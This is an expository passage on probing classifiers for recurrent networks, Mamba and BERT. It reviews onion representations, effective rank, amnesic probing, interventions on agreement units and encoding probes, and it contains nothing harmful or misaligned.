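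In the reversing GRU, the trained probe did worst on the first token, which the decoder writes last, identifying it only 58.7 per cent of the time. But when the decoder received the formula's approximation of the state, it still reversed 99.96 per cent of whole sequences correctly. The state must therefore contain the first token in a form that the decoder can use but a linear probe often cannot.

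### Storing position as strength

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a non-linear form of storage in small GRUs. A token has the same direction in the state wherever it occurs in the sequence, and its position determines only how strongly the network adds it.

Suppose token A has the value 1, token B has the value −1, and each new token is added at 0.4 times the strength of the one before. The sequence A B A is then stored as 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The sum is positive, so the first token is A, because the later tokens together are too weak to change the sign. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second token is B. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is A. The decoder can recover the tokens this way because it receives each token it has written as its next input and can remove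 that token from the state. Csordás and colleagues call this form of storage an "onion" representation.

A linear probe has to read every position at once, and for this toy code it can only set a threshold on a single number. Across the eight possible three-token sequences, the best threshold is always right about the first token, right about the second in six cases, and right about the third in five. In the tensor product formula, each position vector for this code is a single number, so each is a multiple of the others and no weighted sum can separate them.

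In the experiment, GRUs with states of different sizes had to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30. Even the smallest GRU got 95 per cent of the sequences exactly right. Csordás and colleagues then trained several kinds of probe on the state after the last token. One, the peeling probe, identifies the strongest token, subtracts it from the state at the appropriate strength, and repeats the process. Accuracy is in per cent.

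| Components in the state | Linear | MLP | Peeling probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 97 |
| 128 | 31 | 55 | 100 |
| 256 | 89 | 98 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The MLP fails on the smallest of these networks almost as badly as the linear probe. A network can encode information non-linearly in many ways, and a probe with one hidden layer cannot decode all of them.

The 1 per cent figure may understate how readable the tokens are. It must refer to whole sequences, since guessing a single token would be right 3 per cent of the time. A probe that read each of nine tokens correctly 60 per cent of the time would get all nine right in about 1 per cent of sequences. For the same reason, Zhang and McCoy's results are closer to these than they appear. If their trained probes' errors were independent from one token to the next, the probes would read 89 per cent of whole sequences correctly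 from the copying GRU, the same as the linear probe here for a state of that size.

The update gates show how the networks produce the two forms of storage. In the 1,024-component GRU, different components closed their gates sharply at different times, so each position was stored in its own components. In the 64-component GRU, all the gates closed gradually together, and each token entered the state more weakly than the one before. Changing a token in the smaller network's state, at the strength predicted for its position, changed the output as intended in 87 per cent of cases.

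Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to the limited size of the state, since the code needs only 30 directions instead of one for every token in every position. Their control experiment suggests that size is only part of the reason. They trained GRUs of the same sizes without feeding the decoder its previous output, which makes peeling impossible. With 64 components, these networks repeated the sequences perfectly, and a linear probe read 89 per cent of them from the state. A small state can therefore store the tokens in a nearly linear form, and whether it does depends on how the decoder will read them.

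The onion code suits a sequence that the network will need in order or in reverse, but not one whose items it must retrieve in any order. It may help explain how the sentence autoencoder stores its input, which it also has to reproduce in order. A probe could test this directly by decoding one word, removing it from the vector and then trying to decode the next.

### Mamba's state

State-space models such as Mamba are today's widely used recurrent design, and their states combine both forms of storage. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, write the update of Mamba-2 in a form equivalent to

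S(t) = a(t) S(t−1) + Δ(t) b(t) ⊗ x(t)

Here x(t) contains the features of the current token, and b(t) is a "write" vector that the model computes from the token. The model multiplies the two, which ties the token to its write vector as in a tensor product, and adds the result to the state S. The factor a(t), between 0 and 1, weakens everything already stored, so a token's strength in the state also depends on its age. To read the state, the model computes another vector, c(t), and most strongly retrieves the features whose write vectors match it. The gate Δ(t) controls both writing and forgetting. A large value writes the new token strongly and erases more of the old state, much like the update gate in a GRU.

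The way researchers turn the state into a sentence vector therefore matters. Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 numbers in each channel of a small Mamba model's state, which in effect read the state with one fixed vector instead of one computed by the model. Their probe for grammatical acceptability then gave every sentence the same answer, which they attributed to the sentence vectors' average cosine similarity of 0.9999.

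Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9999 can differ more than one might expect. If every vector is the sum of a common part and an independent individual part, the individual part is about 1 per cent as long as the common one. A standard 32-bit number, with its seven significant digits, can easily record a difference of that size. The vector components are also tiny, so small absolute differences can be larger in relative terms. Wagh and Singh point out that the vectors for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. One component is −0.0032 for the first sentence and −0.0033 for the second, a difference of 3 per cent.

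Their other results also count against high cosine similarity as the explanation. On a set of sentence pairs, the model's outputs at the ends of 32-token blocks had an average cosine of 0.9999, and the raw final states had 0.9992. But a probe on such block outputs predicted acceptability with a correlation of 0.246, while the probe on the raw states scored 0. The vector RoBERTa produces for its special first token had a cosine of 0.9985, and a probe on it reached a correlation of 0.265.

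The probe's failure on acceptability therefore looks more like a problem of scale and readout than proof that the information was lost, especially as a probe could read sentiment from the same kind of state. Acceptability is hard to read even from the model's outputs. When the useful differences between states are a hundredth of the size of the part they share, a probe trained for ten passes may do no better than always giving the most common answer, which was right for 69 per cent of the sentences.

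Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, avoided both the averaging and the problem of scale in two much larger Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. They gave linear probes a layer's whole state of 1,048,576 numbers, after subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each prompt named a person and then listed people with their professions, which were drawn at random from a set of 20. The probe had to predict the named person's profession from the state after the model had read later entries in the list.

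The probes recovered the profession from the raw state. Each probe had about 21 million weights, but it could not have succeeded on new prompts by memorising, because the professions were random. The result shows that a raw Mamba state can be linearly readable when researchers keep all of it and put its components on the same scale. Wagh and Singh studied a different property in different models, so the result does not settle whether the small model's state records acceptability.

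Low readability can also reflect weaker storage. When Yarden and colleagues put the word "target" before the relevant entry, the profession became easier to read from the state and could be read in earlier layers. In a matching task with phone numbers, adding the same word more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists. Without the word, a probe could not tell from a token's vector that its entry was the relevant one until nearly ten layers in, and could not tell this from the gates until several layers later. By then, earlier layers had already updated their states without giving the entry much priority.

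### Similar vectors and readable answers

Hoang and colleagues examined how varied the vectors within a text are, using 21 transformers, state-space models and other recurrent or hybrid networks. For each layer they collected the vectors of all the tokens and calculated the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p(k) log p(k))

where p(k) is the share of the k-th singular value, which measures how far the vectors spread in one direction. Vectors spread evenly over ten directions have an effective rank of 10, while vectors that lie almost on a line have a rank close to 1. These are the vectors that each layer passes to the next, not the recurrent states inside the layers.

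At the last layer, transformers retained on average 87.3 per cent of their highest effective rank, and the recurrent models 55.2 per cent. This loss comes from training rather than from recurrence itself, because with random weights the recurrent models had a much higher effective rank at the last layer than the transformers did. The share retained varied widely among recurrent models, from 30.1 per cent in one Mamba model to 93.1 per cent in DeltaNet.

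A narrow spread of vectors is a poor guide to what a probe can read from them. Hoang and colleagues gave the models lists of 35 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and trained linear probes on the last token's vector to predict which of 11 places in the list the pair had come from. Guessing would be right 9.1 per cent of the time. At the last layer, a Mamba-2 model retained only 10.0 per cent of its highest effective rank on this task, and a version with some attention layers retained 11.7 per cent. The probe scored 55.1 per cent on Mamba-2 and 90.8 per cent on the version with attention. DeltaNet kept nearly all its effective rank on average, but the probe scored only 45.1 per cent at its best layer. A linear probe needs at most ten directions to separate 11 answers, and those directions can survive when most others shrink.

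The recurrent models did worst with pairs from the middle of the list, where the probe scored 40.7 per cent on average, against 88.2 for transformers. Size and training text cannot explain all of this gap, because the probe also scored differently on two models with 2.8 billion parameters trained on the same collection. Averaged over all positions, it reached 99.8 per cent at the best layer of Pythia, a transformer, and 70.7 at the best layer of Mamba. The recurrent models' limited state is a likely cause, since they had to store the whole list before they saw the key. In Mamba-2, the number of components in the write vector limits how many items one part of the state can keep fully separate. But the probe was linear and predicted only where the pair had been, so its scores don't measure how many values the models had lost.

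## Does the network use the information that a classifier can find?

Suppose an encoder for film reviews produces vectors with two components, one that is high for favourable reviews and one that marks the tense. The output layer multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 0. A probe can recover the tense perfectly from the vector, but changing the tense component never changes the network's judgement of the review.

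Real networks can easily contain information they do not use, because training does little to remove information that does not hurt performance. A layer may also retain information that an earlier layer used but that is no longer needed. Control tasks cannot detect either case because they do not test what the network does with the vector.

### Properties that the task cannot need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders on data in which a given property could not help with the task. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, an inference dataset, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this set, it cannot help a network choose among the three inference labels. They made one similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

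They trained bidirectional LSTMs on each set and, for comparison, on random MultiNLI samples of the same size. They then ran the matching tasks of Conneau and colleagues with an MLP probe. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent.

| Task and pooling | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, mean | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Tense, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |
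| Subject number, mean | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Subject number, last state | 81.5 | 78.9 |
| Object number, mean | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Object number, last state | 72.7 | 72.8 |

The largest loss was 2.6 points, including for max-pooling and bag-of-vectors encoders. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the mean-pooled encoder on all of MultiNLI but started from random word vectors, its tense score fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Encoders that started from random word vectors also scored about the same whether or not tense varied in their training data.

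The control is imperfect. It holds only the main verb's tense constant, so the tense of other verbs could still have helped with inference. An encoder that kept the other verbs' tense for that reason would do well on the tense task, because the main verb usually has the same tense as most of the verbs in the sentence. The method for selecting past-tense pairs also matched the tense labels of Conneau and colleagues only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included.

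Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to test whether a network encodes information it doesn't need. They made pairs of strings from the letters a and b, and trained an LSTM to judge whether the second string "followed" from the first, which it did if both began with the same letter. They then inserted a c at a random place in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a classifier trained on the LSTM's last state could detect it well above chance. When they made the LSTM smaller, it did the task just as well, but the c became harder to detect. Information the task doesn't require may therefore remain partly because the vector has spare capacity.

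These experiments show that a high probe score is not evidence that the network uses the information. But they don't show that an encoder trained on ordinary inference data doesn't use tense, which it might well need for a pair such as "He left" and "He will leave".

A network can also give a wrong answer even when its state contains the information needed for the right one. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a bidirectional LSTM trained to recover the suffixes of Basque words. Even when it predicted the wrong suffix, probes could largely find the information needed for the right one in its state. But each probe had two hidden layers, so it may have done some of the computation that the network had failed to do.

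### Following a calculation step by step

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to test how a network reaches its answer. They trained a GRU with a 15-component state to read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and output the result at the end.

One way to evaluate the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), which equals −1, is to work out each bracket separately. This recursive strategy has to store the unfinished result whenever a new bracket opens. The cumulative strategy instead keeps one running total and uses the minus signs in front of the open brackets to decide whether to add or subtract the next number. It adds the 3, for example, because the 3 comes after a minus sign inside a bracket that is itself subtracted.

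| Symbol just read | Recursive strategy holds | Cumulative strategy holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Both strategies give the right answer, so we cannot tell from the GRU's output which one it follows. They require different intermediate values, however, so Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the recursive values from the state after each symbol, and another to predict the cumulative values. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the cumulative probe and 0.52 for the recursive probe. Another probe predicted whether the current mode was addition or subtraction, with 93 per cent accuracy on expressions of this length.

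The match with the cumulative strategy was imperfect. The probe's predictions changed a little at every symbol, while the strategy's total changes only at a number. The probe also did badly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))). These should be easy for the cumulative strategy, because it never has to go back to an earlier sign. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU follows the strategy only roughly and probably combines the numbers more gradually.

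This is better evidence of use than a single probe score, because the probe has to match a series of values and do better than a rival account. The running total also becomes the answer once the GRU has read the last number, so the network almost certainly uses it by then. But the low score for the recursive strategy rules out only intermediate results that a linear probe can decode. A GRU can also store items at different strengths, and a linear probe may miss them.

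### Correcting the number of the subject

To test more directly whether a network uses the information a classifier finds, researchers can change the network's state and see whether its output changes. Verb agreement is a convenient case. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", a language model should give "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest". Agreement is harder when an attractor, a noun of the opposite number, comes between the subject and the verb, as "cars" does in "the boy near the cars greets".

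*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. The test sentences had five words between subject and verb, with an attractor three words after the subject. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each time step from subject to verb to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, then tested each probe at every step.

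When the model went on to choose the right verb, the attractor lowered the probes' accuracy only slightly. When it went on to choose the wrong one, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the attractor appeared, and their accuracy fell below 50 per cent after it. Giulianelli and colleagues say that the state no longer contained the information by then. But with two possible answers, accuracy below 50 per cent suggests that the state encoded the wrong number, probably the attractor's.

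The probes trained at the subject also did poorly at later steps, while those trained between the subject and the verb worked fairly well on one another's steps. The LSTM apparently represents number differently at the subject than at the steps between the subject and the verb.

Since the errors seemed to begin at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened there. They paused the model after the subject, applied the probes to the states and memory cells of both layers, and moved these vectors slightly in the direction that would make the probes' answers more correct. For a linear probe with weights w that gives a plural verb the probability p, this amounts to

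h′ = h + 0.5 (y − p) w

where y is 1 if the verb should be plural and 0 if it should be singular. If the right answer is plural and the probe gives it a probability of 0.3, the state moves by 0.35 w. If the probe is already at 0.95, the state moves by only 0.025 w. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

With the intervention, the share of correct verbs rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense versions with the same grammar. The first gain is less reliable than it looks, because it amounts to only three of 41 sentences. The second amounts to 18 of 369. In the 2003 example, the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The intervention clearly lowered the probability of "suggest" and left that of "suggests" almost unchanged.

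The gain shows that moving the state along the direction found by the probe affects the choice of verb several words later. The same kind of move in the idle component that encodes tense would have done nothing. The gain does not mean that the researchers had found a way to make the model better at grammar, because they had, in effect, told it the right answer. Barez and colleagues also warn that such an intervention may change several features at once or work through a pathway the network does not normally use. The result is therefore evidence that the direction can influence the output, but it does not fully explain how the network produces that output.

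### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the mechanism in the same language model. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured verb agreement on sentences built from templates. Two units in the second layer had an especially large effect, unit 988 on agreement with singular subjects and unit 776 on agreement with plural ones. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs for two kinds of sentence with an attractor.

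| Sentence | All units | Without the relevant unit |
|---|---|---|
| "The boy near the cars greets …" | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| "The boys near the car greet …" | 92.0 | 48.0 |

Removing either unit made little difference when the verb came directly after the subject or after one or two adverbs. In these easier sentences, the model could rely on other units that also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on every unit except these two, and it could predict the subject's number until the next noun arrived. After "the boy near the cars", the probe's predictions were almost completely reversed, because the other units track the number of the most recent noun.

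When the relevant kind of subject appears, the input gate of unit 776 or 988 opens and the unit stores the subject's number. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so a later noun cannot overwrite the stored number. To find out what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict each word's depth in the parse tree from the activity of all the units. Unit 1150, which had one of the largest weights in the regression, stays active from the subject to the verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb. Its unusually strong connections to both number units push their forget gates open and their input gates shut.

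Here the researchers used the probe to search for the information, and the evidence that the network uses it came from the connections and ablations. In most sentence types with an attractor, removing the whole group of syntax units hurt agreement more than removing random groups of the same size. The key findings also held when the researchers trained the model from other random starting weights.

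Lakretz and colleagues found that the two number units were almost always right, even in sentences where the model chose the wrong verb. They suspect that the units that track the latest noun sometimes outweigh them. This does not fit easily with the finding of Giulianelli and colleagues that number is already corrupted at the subject. The results may differ because one study used simple templates and the other used text from Wikipedia. They may also differ because the probes read a whole layer and could have relied on the units that track the latest noun.

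### Removing a property

Few properties will have their own units, so researchers also need a way to remove information spread over a whole vector. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, start with an ordinary linear probe. If the probe reads a property along a direction w of length 1, they remove that direction with

h′ = h − (h · w) w

They then train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. They pass the changed vectors to the rest of the network. If the network then performs worse, it probably used the property.

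Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, which is a transformer, not a recurrent network. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy before removal and BERT's word-prediction accuracy afterwards, both in per cent. Before removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct, random directions |
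|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against a majority baseline of 59.3, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced it by 32 points. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the drop in performance, though six are too few to conclude much about probes in general.

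BERT may not have used the phrase boundaries because the task was so easy. It is trained to fill in hidden words, but in this test the words it had to predict were visible in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. BERT therefore seems to make slight use of phrase ends when the words it must predict are hidden.

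A serious objection to amnesic probing is that it may also damage other information. BERT's vectors have 768 components, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. Removing 738 random directions already lowers accuracy to 12.3 per cent, so the further drop to 7.1 per cent when the removed directions are those that predict grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses those relations. Properties also overlap. For example, a word's grammatical relation is correlated with its position in the sentence, so a direction that helps to predict one may also carry information about the other.

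To check whether the removal had also taken out other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back in a small extra vector and retrained the output layer. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy returned to 97.3 per cent, which suggests that the missing labels accounted for the drop. With grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8 per cent, so the removal had taken out other information too. The check is somewhat lenient, because retraining improves accuracy by itself and a correct label can help make up for other losses.

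The errors are also what we would expect from a network that has lost information about word classes. After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT's accuracy on hidden words fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent for conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent for nouns. It sometimes replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

The method removes only the information that a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's lower layers, probes on the layers above could often recover it. The information must have survived in another form, so they advise caution about drawing causal conclusions.

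### Deleting one direction

Many studies delete only the direction found by a single probe. They conclude that the network needs the property if its performance then drops, and that it does not if performance stays the same. *Refit the Probe* (June 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows.

Suppose a vector stores the same answer twice, as (y, y). A probe reads the first component, so researchers delete that component and get (0, y). If the rest of the network also reads the first component, its output collapses even though the vector still contains the answer. If the network reads the second component, its output stays the same even though it needs the answer. Training a new probe on the changed vectors would reveal that the deletion had not removed the answer, because the new probe would read y from the second component.

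The paper tests this on small transformers, Mamba models, LSTMs and GRUs trained on three tasks. In the parity task, the network outputs after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The other two tasks are tracking a series of permutations and tracking the nesting depth of brackets. After one direction was deleted, a new probe came within 2 percentage points of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

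Deleting a single direction reduced the parity and permutation networks' accuracy above guessing by at most 4.9 per cent. An appendix gives losses of 19 and 32 per cent for two of the parity networks, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Removing directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, reduced accuracy above guessing by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by no more than 4 per cent, so the properties that had seemed unused were apparently essential.

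The paper's own argument weakens this result for the recurrent networks. Removing 100 of the 128 directions in the LSTM trained on parity took away nearly all its ability to do the task, but a new probe could still read parity from its state with 86 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The removal destroyed something the LSTM used, perhaps the particular form in which it reads parity, but did not make the information unavailable.

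In one of the Mamba models, a linear probe could do no better than guess the parity after 23 directions were removed, but the model still solved the task perfectly. It must have used parity in a form that the probe could not detect, or obtained it in another way. Refitting the probe can show that a removal was incomplete, but a linear probe's failure does not guarantee that all the information was removed.

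The layer where a property is easiest to read may be the wrong place to intervene. In the paper's pretrained Mamba model, fine-tuned to track bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at layer 23 (99.0 per cent). Deleting the probe's direction at that layer lowered the model's accuracy by less than 1 point, while doing the same at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points.

### Predicting the vector from the properties

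Ordinary probes cannot show which of two properties has more influence on a vector. A linear probe might identify the speaker 94.5 per cent of the time in one layer of wav2vec2, and a probe in another layer might identify the phone 70.3 per cent of the time. The two tasks have different numbers of possible answers and different baselines, so the scores do not show whether the network gives more weight to speakers or phones.

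Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, propose reversing the test. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that receives a list of known properties and predicts the network's vector. Jalouzot and colleagues had used properties to predict the distances between vectors, while this method predicts the vectors themselves. Its score is the share of their variance that the regression fails to explain:

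unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total squared variation of the vectors

The researchers then leave out one set of properties and fit the regression again. The increase in unexplained variance measures what that set contributes beyond all the others. Suppose the current sound and the speaker affect separate components of a set of vectors, and account for 90 per cent and 1 per cent of the variation. If those components contain little noise, an ordinary probe can identify both the sound and the speaker perfectly. With the encoding probe, leaving out the sound raises the unexplained variance by 0.90, compared with only 0.01 for the speaker.

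Shen and colleagues found such differences in real transformers. In wav2vec2, and in a version fine-tuned to recognise speech, acoustic and phonetic features contributed more than the speaker's identity in every layer. In a version trained to identify speakers, the top layers encoded almost only the speaker's identity. An ordinary probe could still identify phones well above the baseline, but phonetic features explained hardly any of the variation in those layers.

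The method also helps separate properties that go together, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. Hewitt and colleagues had separated these two by also giving the probe the word, but an encoding probe can account for many such overlaps at once. When Shen and colleagues included word vectors among the properties, leaving out syntactic features still made the predictions worse, both for BERT and for the speech models. Those networks therefore represent some syntax that the identity of the words does not explain. The word vectors contributed more than the syntactic features, but this comparison depends partly on how much detail is used to describe each property, and a word vector holds far more than a few grammatical labels.

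An encoding probe still only observes the network, so it cannot show what the network uses. A property can also matter without explaining much variation. In the LSTM studied by Lakretz and colleagues, two of the 650 units in the second layer carry the subject's number past an attractor. They would account for very little of that layer's variation, but switching off the relevant one reduces verb agreement accuracy to about chance.
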